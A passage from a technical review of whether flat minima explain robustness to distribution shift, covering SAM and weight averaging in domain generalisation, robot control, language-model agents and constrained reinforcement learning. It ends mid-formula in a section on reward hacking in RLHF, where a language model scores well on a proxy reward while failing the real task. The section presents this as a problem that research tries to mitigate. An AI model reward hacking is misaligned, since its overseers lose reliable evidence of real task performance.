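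A comparison with true ensembles is more informative, because an ensemble has no single location in weight space and so cannot owe its accuracy to a flat region. With the random classifier, Ramé and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of 20 networks gave 67.1% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for averaging their weights and 64.6% for the best single network chosen on held-out data. With the better classifier start, averaging weights did slightly better than averaging predictions, at 67.6% compared with 67.2%. Most of the gain from averaging therefore appears without a flat minimum, although flatness might still explain the small differences between averaging weights and averaging predictions.

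In Ramé and colleagues' runs on DomainBed, ordinary training reached 64.6%, higher than the baseline in the SWAD table and about equal to SAM's 64.5%. The difference between the two baselines is as large as SAM's entire reported gain, and part of it comes from tuning.

### The case for flatness

Cha and colleagues had already considered one rival explanation, that SWAD produces networks that are better in every respect for reasons unrelated to flatness. They tested Mixup and CutMix, which train on combinations of two images and usually improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Neither helped on unseen domains, while SWA and SAM helped on both kinds of data. This suggests that better ordinary generalisation isn't enough to improve accuracy on unseen domains. The result doesn't rule out the ensemble explanation, under which SWA should also help where Mixup does not.

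They also bound the loss on an unseen domain by the sum of the worst training loss within a radius of the weights, half the average distance between the training domains and the unseen one, and a term for the limited amount of data. Ramé and colleagues object that flatness affects only the first term, not the distance between domains. A given reduction in sharpness lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent, so the bound cannot explain why averaging helps so much under shift. Zhang and colleagues' bound for FAD has a similar distance term, which they acknowledge training cannot change. They reply in effect that one should reduce the term one can. This is a reasonable design principle, but lowering an upper bound need not lower the error itself.

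The strongest argument for flatness is that the two experiments measured it differently. Ramé and colleagues used the Hessian trace, which measures curvature at the weights themselves, and found SAM about as flat as MA. Cha and colleagues measured the rise in loss at a distance from the weights and found SWAD flatter than SAM. A network in the middle of a wide, flat-bottomed valley may have the same trace as one near its edge but will be flatter by the second measure. If flatness over a distance is what matters, SWAD's higher accuracy agrees with the hypothesis after all. The experiments used different datasets and slightly different ways of averaging, so they do not settle which measure is right. It would help to measure the rise in loss at a distance for SWAD combined with SAM. If the combination is flatter than SWAD alone by that measure too, its lower accuracy would be strong evidence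 against the hypothesis.

### Flat on average, sharp in one domain

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *DGSAM*, defend flatness by arguing that SAM disappoints because it flattens the wrong loss. SAM flattens the average loss over all the training domains, which can be flat even where the loss for each domain is steep.

For example, suppose a model has one weight x, and its losses on two domains near x = 0 are 1 + 10x and 1 − 10x. Increasing x by 0.05 raises the first loss from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the second from 1 to 0.5, so the average stays at 1. By the worst-rise measure with ρ = 0.05, the average loss has a sharpness of zero, but each domain's loss has a sharpness of 0.5. Song and colleagues call such places fake flat minima and prove that lower sharpness of the average loss does not guarantee lower average sharpness across the domains. In their two-weight example, both SGD and SAM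 ended at a fake flat minimum although a better one was available. Plots of the loss around a ResNet trained with SAM on PACS also look flat for the average but sharper for individual styles.

This can only happen to a large extent if the network still makes errors on the training domains. As with single examples, one domain's loss is at most S times the average over S domains. If the network fits every domain perfectly, each domain's sharpness is therefore at most S times the sharpness of the average loss, or three times on PACS. This limit doesn't apply to the example above because both losses start at 1 instead of 0. The problem arises when domains pull the weights in different directions, as in Ballas and Diou's argument about conflicting gradients.

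Their remedy, DGSAM, moves uphill in several stages, using the gradient of one domain at a time, so that the loss rises in every domain. It saves these gradients and reuses them for the downhill step. With S training domains, it needs S + 1 domain gradients per step, compared with 2S for SAM. On PACS, that is four instead of six. Song and colleagues report that DGSAM gave lower sharpness in the individual training domains than SAM and higher accuracy on DomainBed than earlier methods. This is some evidence that flatness helps, but using each domain's gradient separately may also change which features the network learns.

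Low sharpness in every training domain still guarantees nothing about an unseen domain. The limit of S times the average applies only to domains included in the average. As with the CLIP models, the training loss can be flat in a direction that strongly affects performance on sketches.

Ramé and colleagues measured the Hessian trace on OfficeHome's artworks as well as on the training domains. SAM was flat on both, however, and still less accurate on the artworks than MA, so poor transfer of flatness doesn't explain its results. Low sharpness on the unseen domain is also ambiguous, because the loss has little curvature wherever a network is confident, even if it is wrong.

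### What a test of mediation would need

SAM can lower sharpness and raise accuracy without the lower sharpness causing the higher accuracy. Any part of its effect on accuracy that comes through sharpness is called the mediated effect. Suppose SAM lowers some measure of sharpness from 100 to 40 and lowers the error on an unseen domain from 36% to 34%. If each reduction of 10 in sharpness lowers the error by 0.1 percentage points when nothing else changes, the lower sharpness accounts for 0.6 of the 2 points, and the other 1.4 must come from other effects of SAM.

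It is difficult to isolate the effect of sharpness on accuracy. Rescaling the weights can change some measures of sharpness without affecting accuracy, so a test needs a measure that rescaling cannot change. Changing the learning rate or the amount of augmentation, or using SAM, alters sharpness but also affects accuracy in other ways. Schapiro and Zhao list several other effects of SAM that researchers have found, including simpler internal features, a better balance between features and less fitting of wrongly labelled examples. Wen and colleagues' theoretical examples also suggest that something besides low sharpness must explain why SAM generalises.

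One way to test whether flatness itself improves robustness is to reduce sharpness by several unrelated methods. If flatness is the cause, equal reductions should bring roughly equal gains, whatever the method. The existing results don't show this. SAM and MA produced networks that were similarly flat by the Hessian trace but differed in accuracy, and combining the two methods lowered sharpness further without improving accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues often found that SAM improved accuracy on corrupted images while making the minima sharper by their measures. Someone who thinks flatness is the cause can argue that these experiments used the wrong measure, but then has to specify the right one before seeing the accuracies.

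To test whether SAM's benefits depend on flatness, researchers could train with SAM while adding a penalty that holds sharpness at the level ordinary training reaches. If SAM still improved performance on unseen domains, flatness could not be responsible for the gain. The penalty might itself harm performance, so a control group would need the same penalty without SAM. For weight averaging, comparing averaged weights with averaged predictions already serves a similar purpose, because an ensemble that averages predictions has the diversity of its models without the flat location.

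All the groups would also need the same amount of tuning and a similar training loss, since confidence on the training data affects many measures of sharpness. The test would need to include several kinds of shift, because averaging helps when the inputs look unfamiliar but not when the labelling rule changes. It would also need to cover larger networks, since the main experiments with SWAD, FAD, DiWA and DGSAM all used the same 50-layer ResNet, which has 23 million weights and is small by current standards.

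## Control policies tested under changed dynamics and noisy actions

A policy's actions partly determine the situations it is tested in, whereas classifiers in a comparison are all tested on the same images. For example, a walking robot that leans too far forward has to choose its next action from a posture that was rare in training. A small change to a policy's weights can therefore change both its action in a given situation and which situations arise.

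For policies, the counterpart of the loss landscape is the return surface, the expected return as a function of the weights. Training maximizes return, so a flat maximum takes the place of a flat minimum. The surface can be very steep because small errors add up over an episode. A robot with a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, for example, gets through 1,000 steps without falling about 37% of the time. If a slight change in the weights raises that chance to 0.3%, it gets through only about 5% of the time.

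In *Cliff Diving* (2022), Ryan Sullivan and colleagues plotted return surfaces for common test environments and found many cliffs, where the return drops suddenly as the weights move in the direction of a training update. Nate Rahn and colleagues, in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (2023), found that a single further update can produce a wide range of returns. Two policies with the same return can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to failing.

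### From flat weights to tolerated action errors

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the most direct argument that flat maxima make policies robust. Their proof covers policies that choose a mean action for each situation and add normal noise of fixed size. It relies on two definitions:

- At an E-flat reward maximum, the expected return stays exactly the same for every weight change of length up to E, and falls for some longer change.
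- For a Δ-action robust policy, the expected return stays exactly the same when anyone adds errors of length up to Δ to its actions, and falls for some larger error.

Their Proposition 1 states that a policy at an E-flat maximum is Δ*-action robust, where

Δ* ≤ ‖J‖E + terms of order E².

J is the matrix of derivatives of the mean action with respect to the weights, and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a weight change. If E = 0.1 and ‖J‖ = 3, Δ* is at most about 0.3.

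The inequality gives an upper bound on Δ*, but a guarantee of robustness would need a lower bound. Even a policy that tolerates action errors of only 0.001 satisfies the inequality. Lee and Yoon discuss ways to keep ‖J‖ small, such as weight decay and gradient clipping, but a smaller ‖J‖ only lowers the upper bound on the errors the policy can tolerate.

The proof starts from a weight change ε of length up to E. This shifts the mean action at time t by δₜ, which is approximately Jε and so has length at most about ‖J‖E. Because the action is normally distributed, shifting its mean by δₜ has the same effect as adding δₜ to the sampled action. Since ε leaves the return unchanged, so do these action errors. The argument is sound up to this point, but the proof then concludes that the return is unchanged for all action errors of that length, including errors that no weight change can produce.

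A policy can be at a flat maximum in its weights and still not be robust to action errors. Suppose a policy controls two motors with one weight θ and always outputs the actions (θ, 0). The return is 1 − 100a₂² when the first action a₁ is between −1 and 1, and lower otherwise. If we ignore the policy's own noise, θ = 0 is a flat maximum with radius E = 1, and the Jacobian of the actions with respect to θ has norm ‖J‖ = 1. An error of 0.1 in the second motor lowers the return from 1 to 0. The policy is not Δ-action robust for any positive Δ, because any error in a₂ lowers the return, and flatness in θ doesn't limit that loss when θ has no effect on a₂.

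Real policy networks usually have an adjustable offset for each action, which prevents this simple failure. Changing an offset by 0.01 shifts that motor's command by 0.01 at every step, so flatness up to E guarantees that the policy tolerates constant errors up to length E. Random noise is harder to reproduce with a weight change because it takes a new value at every step. HalfCheetah, one of the robots in their experiments, has six motors and runs for 1,000 steps, so noise adds 6,000 independent numbers per episode, and a single weight change would have to match them all. Classifiers had the same difficulty when different images needed different weight changes.

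Lee and Yoon offer only an informal argument for changed rewards and changed physics. They apply the argument about shifting valleys in the loss to peaks in the reward. If the reward surface shifts sideways, a policy on a broad peak loses less reward than one on a narrow peak. This argument also assumes that a change moves broad peaks no farther than narrow ones.

### Three simulated robots

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Lee and Yoon used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to train HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper (one leg) and Walker2d (two legs). Their baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that collects episodes and limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. SAM+PPO adds SAM's uphill move, with a radius of 0.008 or 0.01. They trained both methods only in the unaltered environment, with the same settings.

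The comparison also included two methods designed for robustness. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a policy against an opponent that disturbs it. Robust natural actor-critic (RNAC) optimises for the worst case within a range of possible dynamics. Each method used five random seeds, and each evaluation used 100 test runs. The table gives the average return before and after each change.

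| Change | Robot | PPO | RNAC | RARL | SAM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise of 0.2 | HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 5,484 → 2,014 | 4,996 → 3,412 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| Action noise of 0.2 | Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 3,445 → 1,321 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| Action noise of 0.2 | Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 4,147 → 652 | 4,020 → 764 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | HalfCheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 | 5,485 → 4,844 | 6,561 → 6,016 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
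| Torso 20% heavier | Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,303 → 1,759 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
| Torso 20% heavier | Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 | 4,373 → 741 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction 12% lower | HalfCheetah | 4,723 → 4,774 | 5,446 → 5,422 | 6,560 → 6,516 | 6,562 → 6,539 |
| Friction 12% lower | Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,653 → 679 | 3,136 → 2,161 | 3,500 → 2,728 |
| Friction 12% lower | Walker2d | 4,996 → 4,756 | 4,438 → 3,844 | 4,426 → 2,828 | 5,073 → 5,134 |

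SAM+PPO had the highest return in all nine altered conditions. With action noise on HalfCheetah, it kept 76% of its return, while PPO kept 31%. RARL lost fewer points than SAM+PPO in only one case, Hopper with action noise (1,174 against 1,454), but it still kept a slightly smaller share of its return. To reach a return of 3,000 on Hopper, SAM+PPO took 8% longer than PPO, while RARL took more than four times as long as PPO.

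SAM+PPO was only partly robust to higher friction. When friction on Hopper was 24% higher than in training, its return fell from 3,588 to 1,571, though PPO's fell further, from 3,169 to 581. In a separate test, adding noise to the rewards during training lowered PPO's final return on HalfCheetah by 23% and SAM+PPO's by 8%. That test measures how well a method learns from an unreliable signal, not how well a trained policy copes with a change.

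SAM+PPO also had higher returns than PPO before any change, by 37% on HalfCheetah in the first row. It had evidently learned better policies in general, and a better gait may also be more stable. Two simpler tasks help to separate robustness from generally better performance because both methods started from equal returns. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, both scored 500, and noise in the action choices reduced this to 464 for PPO and 481 for SAM+PPO. In LunarLander, both started at 200, and PPO fell to 175 and SAM+PPO to 188. SAM still helped on these tasks, but much less. CartPole caps the score at 500, which can hide differences between policies.

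Some of the reported figures may be wrong. RARL's return on the unaltered HalfCheetah is 4,996 in one row of the table and about 6,560 in two others, so those rows must come from different policies or contain an error. Lee and Yoon also repeated the tests with another training method, TRPO. Its results under changed mass and friction match PPO's exactly, and those for TRPO with SAM differ from SAM+PPO's by exactly 1,000 on HalfCheetah and by at most 2 elsewhere. This looks like a copying error, so the mass and friction results for TRPO add no independent evidence. The action-noise results do differ from PPO's, and on HalfCheetah TRPO kept 31% of its return while TRPO with SAM kept 72%.

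### Did flatness make the difference?

Lee and Yoon confirmed that SAM made the policies flatter, as measured by both the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the LPF measure. The table compares the eigenvalues with the share of return each policy kept, calculated from Lee and Yoon's figures.

| Robot | Largest eigenvalue, PPO | Largest eigenvalue, SAM+PPO | Return kept under action noise, PPO and SAM+PPO | Return kept with heavier torso, PPO and SAM+PPO |
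|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,193 | 276 | 31% and 76% | 80% and 95% |
| Hopper | 131 | 81 | 46% and 61% | 48% and 100% |
| Walker2d | 7,240 | 272 | 12% and 40% | 16% and 102% |

Under action noise, robustness improved most on HalfCheetah, where sharpness fell 55-fold, and least on Hopper, where it fell by only 38%, as one would expect if flatness were the cause. With a heavier torso, however, HalfCheetah improved least, partly because PPO had less return to lose there. But on Hopper, the loss of return went from half to none, and a 38% reduction in sharpness seems unlikely to explain so large a change.

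The usual objection, that rescaling weights can change sharpness without changing the policy, mostly does not apply here. The networks use tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs, so multiplying one layer's weights and dividing the next layer's by the same factor generally changes the policy. A more serious problem is that the experiment compares training methods rather than ranking many policies from the same method by sharpness, so some other effect of SAM could have produced the robustness.

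SAM+PPO does not directly flatten the return surface. It collects episodes with the current weights, then perturbs the weights to increase PPO's loss on those same episodes. That loss depends on how likely the new weights make the actions already taken and on estimates of how good those actions were, but not on the new situations the perturbed policy would have reached. The radius was also small. On HalfCheetah, changing the offsets within the radius of 0.008 can reproduce constant motor errors of at most 0.008, while the test noise had a standard deviation 25 times as large.

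A navigation task shows how flatness might be connected with robustness. A simulated agent had to reach a goal beyond two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. PPO learned the shortest route, through the gap, while SAM+PPO learned to keep a safer distance. A policy that passes close to an obstacle collides if a change in its weights or an error in its motors slightly alters its actions, so a policy that keeps its distance should be both flatter with respect to its weights and more robust to motor errors. This argument gives no reason to expect flatness to help with disturbances that don't resemble the effect of any weight change.

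### Trading peak return for tolerance

Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, found that robustness involved a trade-off. They used a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in an action affects the robot's later motion. Short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC) trains policies with these gradients and needs fewer samples than PPO, which estimates its gradients from random trials. But forces change abruptly when a foot hits the ground, which makes the reward surface rugged, and Bochem and colleagues suspected that SHAC settles on narrow peaks.

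They first varied the stiffness and damping of the ground contact for Ant, a four-legged robot. SHAC's return was higher than PPO's near SHAC's best conditions, but it fell faster away from them. They then combined SHAC with adaptive SAM, a version of SAM based on adaptive sharpness, and trained three policies per method on Ant and on Humanoid, a two-legged robot.

The noise test replaced each motor command a with (1 − λ)a + λn, where n is a random number between −1 and 1. At λ = 0.15, this weakens the command by 15% and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it tests weaker motors as well as noisy ones. On Ant, SHAC's return dropped steeply at a λ of around 0.05. SHAC with adaptive SAM had no such drop, and its return stayed above PPO's up to a λ of about 0.15. Adaptive SAM also made SHAC more tolerant of changed friction, and on Humanoid the combination was roughly as tolerant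 as PPO.

With a larger SAM radius, returns were lower close to the training conditions but declined more slowly as noise increased. Bochem and colleagues attribute this to flatter minima but report no measurement of sharpness. They also found that a larger radius slows learning. They compared the policies after the same number of samples, so those with a larger radius may have tolerated noise better partly because they had specialised less. Training took 1.7 times as long on Ant and 1.9 times as long on Humanoid.

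### Fifty policies with noisy observations

Comparing many policies from a single algorithm avoids some of the problems of comparing methods. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained 50 policies with PPO for each of two chaotic systems: the Lorenz system (three equations from a model of convection) and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (which describes unstable waves).

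Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives a policy a bonus for choosing its actions more randomly. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues trained ten policies on exact observations for each of five bonus sizes, including zero. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies had the same objective after that. After training, the researchers added random errors to the observations and measured the rise in the cost of control as a fraction of its original value. A rise from 10 to 13, for example, would be 0.3.

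On the Lorenz system, policies trained with larger bonuses tended to have smaller rises. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the rise shrank as the bonus increased to an intermediate value, then grew again at the largest bonus.

They used the trace of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a policy's action probabilities are to its weights, as an indicator of flatness. Groups of less robust policies had more high trace values. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the trace went back up at the largest bonus, and robustness went back down. This reversal makes the match more interesting, because a quantity that only fell as the bonus rose would not have shown it. However, they compared the distributions for different bonus sizes and did not calculate a correlation across the 50 policies.

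The Fisher information also contains no costs or rewards, so it does not measure the curvature of the return surface. For one action with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its trace over the weights that set μ is

average of |∂μ/∂θ|² / σ².

If σ doubles and the mean action stays the same, the trace falls to a quarter. A bonus for randomness encourages a larger σ, and if σ remains somewhat larger at the end of training, the policy will appear flatter even if its mean actions are no less sensitive to its weights. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest that the measure is related to the Hessian of the objective, but they do not establish how closely.

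The product of the norms of the network's layers also followed much the same pattern. This product limits how much an error in the observation can change the mean action, so it offers a more direct explanation. Training with a bonus may simply have made the actions less sensitive to observations. But this explanation is specific to this kind of shift. Among the classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained, a similar product tended to rank networks in the wrong order.

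### Flatter models of the world

Some agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts the next situation and reward. The planner tries out sequences of actions in the model before the agent acts. Prediction errors compound along these sequences. An error that grows by 10% at each step is 6.7 times as large after 20 steps.

Planning with a learned world model creates a distribution shift even when the real physics stays the same. The model is trained on situations the agent has already visited, but the planner selects actions with a high predicted return, which draws it towards situations where the model overestimates the return. Ramasubramanian, Freed and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning by Converging to Flatter Minima*, applied SAM to the world model's training loss and left the planner and policy components unchanged. Their method therefore targets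 flatness in the prediction loss, not in the return surface.

SAM reduced measured sharpness and the error in predicted returns. It also raised returns on HumanoidBench (simulated humanoid robots), Atari-100k (video games learned from little experience), and DeepMind Control tasks with many joints. The gains were especially large where states and actions had many dimensions. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also derive PAC-Bayes bounds that connect sharpness to the gap between the best policy in the model and the best policy in reality.

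Lower prediction error plausibly explains the higher returns, and it fits the idea that flatness helps with the shift that planning creates. Changed dynamics are a harder test, because even a world model that predicted a robot's motion perfectly during training will be wrong if one of the robot's legs later becomes heavier.

### Language-model agents with altered weights

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, studied policies that act by writing commands. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They then altered the trained policy instead of its environment, by adding noise to its internal signals, removing some of its weights or channels, or rounding its weights to fewer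 bits. Engineers often remove or round a model's weights so that it takes fewer resources to run.

Multiplying an internal signal by 1.1 has the same effect as multiplying the weights that the next step applies to it by 1.1. The noise test is therefore close to measuring the average-case adaptive sharpness of the success rate with respect to one set of weights. It tests flatness directly, but by itself it doesn't measure how well the policy handles unfamiliar situations.

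Wang and colleagues propose stable perturbation-robust policy optimisation (SPrPO), which adds random noise to the signals during training. It adds less noise to a signal if small changes to it have large effects. They compared SPrPO with ordinary training, with equal noise on every signal, and with SAM. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. The last two rows use the unaltered policies.

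| Test | Ordinary training | Equal noise | SAM | SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, unaltered policy | 57.0% | 50.6% | 52.3% | 60.0% |
| WebShop, signal noise of 0.2 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 15.2% | 30.1% |
| WebShop, 20% of channels removed | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 12.4% |
| WebShop, 6-bit weights | 45.2% | 39.8% | 34.9% | 55.7% |
| ALFWorld, in-distribution tasks | 89.0% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| ALFWorld, out-of-distribution tasks | 86.1% | 88.8% | 83.1% | 89.6% |

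A small change can ruin a whole episode. One ordinarily trained agent bought the right garment in five steps. After rounding to six bits, it found the garment and chose the right colour, but then selected the same size twelve times in a row until it ran out of steps.

SAM did worse than ordinary training in 21 of the 22 WebShop conditions, the opposite of its effect on the simulated robots. Training collapsed with a radius of 0.1, so Wang and colleagues reduced the radius to 0.005. Their version also perturbs internal signals rather than all the weights, so this result does not rule out other ways of using SAM with language models. But on ALFWorld with 4-bit weights, SAM was the best of the four methods, at 59.6% compared with 48.1% for SPrPO. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to another kind of language-model training, which uses reasoning problems whose answers a program can check, and cites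 Lee and Yoon's findings as a reason to expect benefits.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of their updates produces robust policies. But they define a policy as robust if its return under a perturbation rarely falls far below its average return under perturbations. A policy whose success rate drops from 60% to 2% under every perturbation meets this definition, because it performs equally badly under all of them. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence than the theorem that SPrPO works.

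On ALFWorld with signal noise of 0.2, SPrPO's success rate was about 11 points higher than ordinary training's on in-distribution tasks and 10 points higher on out-of-distribution tasks. Without noise, it was 5.0 points higher on in-distribution tasks and 3.5 points higher on out-of-distribution tasks. SPrPO made the policy much more tolerant of changes to its internal signals and somewhat better overall, but it did not narrow the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tasks. SAM raised the unaltered policy's success rate by 1.4 points on in-distribution tasks and lowered it by 3.0 points on out-of-distribution tasks, although a loss of that size is close to the variation between runs.

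## Policies trained under safety constraints or imperfect rewards

The robots in the previous section pursued a single goal, a high return. Designers often want a limit as well, for instance that a delivery robot reaches its destinations without driving through crowds. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) expresses such a limit by giving the policy two signals at each step, a reward and a cost that is never negative. If J_r is the expected total reward and J_c the expected total cost, the task is to

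maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ β,

where β is the highest expected cost the designer will accept. Many training methods combine the two totals into one objective, called the Lagrangian:

J_λ = J_r − λ(J_c − β).

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes cost. Training raises λ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit.

### A flat objective can hide a steep cost

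A policy can be at a flat maximum of J_λ even if small weight changes greatly alter its cost, because a rise in reward can offset the rise in cost. Suppose a policy has one weight x, a return of 100 + 50x − x², and a cost of 10 + 25x. If the cost limit is 10, the best permitted policy is at x = 0, and the matching multiplier is λ = 2.

| x | Return | Cost | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 89.96 | 5 | 99.96 |
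| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 109.96 | 15 | 99.96 |

Moving x to 0.2 lowers the combined objective by only 0.04, but it takes the cost 50% over the limit.

At the best permitted policy, the slope of J_λ is zero, so the slope of the return equals λ times the slope of the cost. If a higher cost limit would allow a higher return, neither the return nor the cost has zero slope, and their contributions to J_λ cancel exactly. The sharpness of J_λ therefore leaves out the largest effect of a small weight change on the cost. A policy at the limit also has no slack, so about half of all small random weight changes push its cost over the limit. The sharpness of J_c has to be measured separately to tell whether the constraint will still hold after such changes.

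### A pessimistic policy update

In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) apply SAM to safe exploration, which aims to limit the cost an agent incurs while it learns. They also want to avoid rare episodes with very high cost, which a limit on the average allows. For example, a policy that has zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the hundredth has an average cost of 10.

Their method, sharpness-aware policy optimisation (SHAPO), modifies TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy's action probabilities. One update works as follows:

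1. Collect episodes with the current policy and estimate from them how the combined objective changes with the weights. Call the gradient of this estimate g.
2. Move to nearby weights where the estimate is as low as possible.
3. Compute the gradient again at these worse weights, using the same episodes.
4. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary TRPO step with the second gradient.

SAM's uphill move has a fixed length in weight space. SHAPO instead limits the average KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities to a small number δ. To second order, the divergence is ½εᵀFε, where ε is the weight change and F is the Fisher information matrix, so the move is

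ε = −√(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g.

Suppose a policy has two weights with equal slopes, and the entries of F are 100 for the first and 1 for the second because the first affects the action probabilities much more. With δ = 0.005, SHAPO changes the first weight by about −0.001 and the second by about −0.1. A Euclidean move of the same length would change both by about −0.07, with a divergence about 50 times as large. A small divergence matters because the episodes come from the current policy, and the estimate is only reliable for policies that act similarly.

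Mani and colleagues interpret SHAPO's move as pessimism about uncertain weights. They model the uncertainty as a normal distribution around the current weights with covariance F⁻¹/n, where n is the number of independent samples. They prove that if δ = z²/(2n), SHAPO moves to the most probable weights among those whose estimated performance falls in the worst 5% of this distribution. Here z = −1.645 is the 5% point of the standard normal distribution. The setting that most often worked best, δ = 0.0001, corresponds to about 13,500 samples.

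The algebra is correct, but the interpretation is imprecise. The agent's weights are known exactly, whereas the results of its actions are uncertain, and F contains no costs or rewards. Still, F is small for weights that matter only in rarely visited situations, so SHAPO perturbs these weights more. This is sensible if uncertainty is greatest in those situations.

The implied level of pessimism is also hard to take literally. If all 10 million steps of a training run counted as independent samples, δ = 0.0001 would mean preparing for an outcome 45 standard deviations below the mean. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that successive samples are correlated and that the effective sample size is unknown. They also tried fixing the percentile and letting δ shrink as data accumulated. Percentiles of 1% and 40% both worked well, although the 1% setting allows a divergence about 84 times as large,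 so the results do not seem to depend on choosing the right level of pessimism.

### Do rare unsafe actions count for more?

Mani and colleagues also calculate how SHAPO treats individual actions. In their example, a policy faces a single situation and draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average on the combined objective, and they call actions with a negative advantage unsafe. The table shows how strongly one action influences the mean when its advantage is −10 or +10 and SHAPO is allowed to shift the mean by 0.1.

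| Distance of the action from the mean | Ordinary gradient | SHAPO, unsafe action | SHAPO, safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 23.1 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 30 | 39.0 | 22.9 |

Rare unsafe actions get more weight and rare safe ones get less, as they should for a cautious learner. The effect is reversed for common actions, those within about one standard deviation of the mean.

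But the calculation gives each action its own perturbation, while SHAPO uses one for the whole batch. Suppose most of a batch pushes the mean to the right. SHAPO then perturbs the mean to the left, which makes a rare unsafe action three units to the right even less likely under the perturbed policy. The weight of that action falls from 30 to 22.9, although the policy is about to move towards it, and only unsafe actions on the left gain weight.

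"Unsafe" also has an unusual meaning here. With λ = 2, an action that earns 5 more reward than average and incurs 2 more cost has an advantage of +1, so it counts as safe. This problem also comes from the combined objective, and SHAPO's versions for constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO) avoid it by treating cost and reward separately. CPO uses both gradients in each update, while CRPO reduces the cost whenever it exceeds the limit and increases the reward otherwise.

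### Fewer failures during training

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four constrained methods and trained each version with five random seeds. In two Safety Gym tasks, a simulated agent had to reach a goal or press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 10. In two MuJoCo tasks, Ant and Walker2d had to run fast, and every fall counted as a violation.

SHAPO improved safety, return or both in every comparison. Sauté RL, which includes the remaining cost allowance in the policy's input, had the lowest cost rate of the original methods on the goal task, and SHAPO lowered it further without reducing the return. With PIDLag, which adjusts λ by feedback control, SHAPO gave a better trade-off between cost and return at every starting value of λ tested. SHAPO also reduced the cost of the worst episodes, measured by the 95th percentile of episode cost on Ant and the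 80th on Walker2d. On Walker2d the 95th percentile stayed near one, so at least one episode in twenty probably still ended in a fall.

In the ablations, perturbations measured by the Fisher matrix consistently beat Euclidean ones. Most of the safety gain came from perturbing the policy. Perturbing only the critic, the network that estimates future reward and safety cost, did not make exploration safer and sometimes raised the safety cost, because a squared-error loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates of danger equally. Perturbing both worked best. A run on the goal task took 100 minutes instead of 85.

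In a further test without constraints, SHAPO helped PPO considerably on Ant and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, but little on HalfCheetah, where falling doesn't end it. Mani and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works by avoiding disasters. But Lee and Yoon's SAM+PPO did well on HalfCheetah too, so the two ways of seeking flatness seem to have different effects.

Some of the gain may come from tuning, since SHAPO's two settings were tuned while the other settings stayed at values optimised for the original methods. Mani and colleagues also do not report sharpness, so it is unclear whether the safer policies were flatter.

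Mani and colleagues measured all the costs during training in an unchanged environment, which is the main limitation for distribution shift. They did not test finished policies with heavier bodies, different friction or noisier motors. Training does involve a kind of shift, since each update leads the agent into new situations, but a policy that meets its cost limit on a dry floor may still exceed it on a wet one.

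### When the reward itself is wrong

A safety constraint protects people only if the quantity it limits measures the harm they care about, and rewards have the same weakness. Language models are usually trained on a proxy reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while failing at the real task.

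This is also a problem of distribution shift, because the reward model was trained on responses from the original policy. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original but also limits what it can learn.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose steering the policy towards places where the proxy is accurate. They argue that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp maxima of the proxy, so they penalise the squared length of the policy's gradient. In practice the program computes a gradient g₁, moves the weights by a small multiple ε of it in the direction that lowers the proxy return, computes a second gradient g₂ on the same responses, and updates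 with

g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε,

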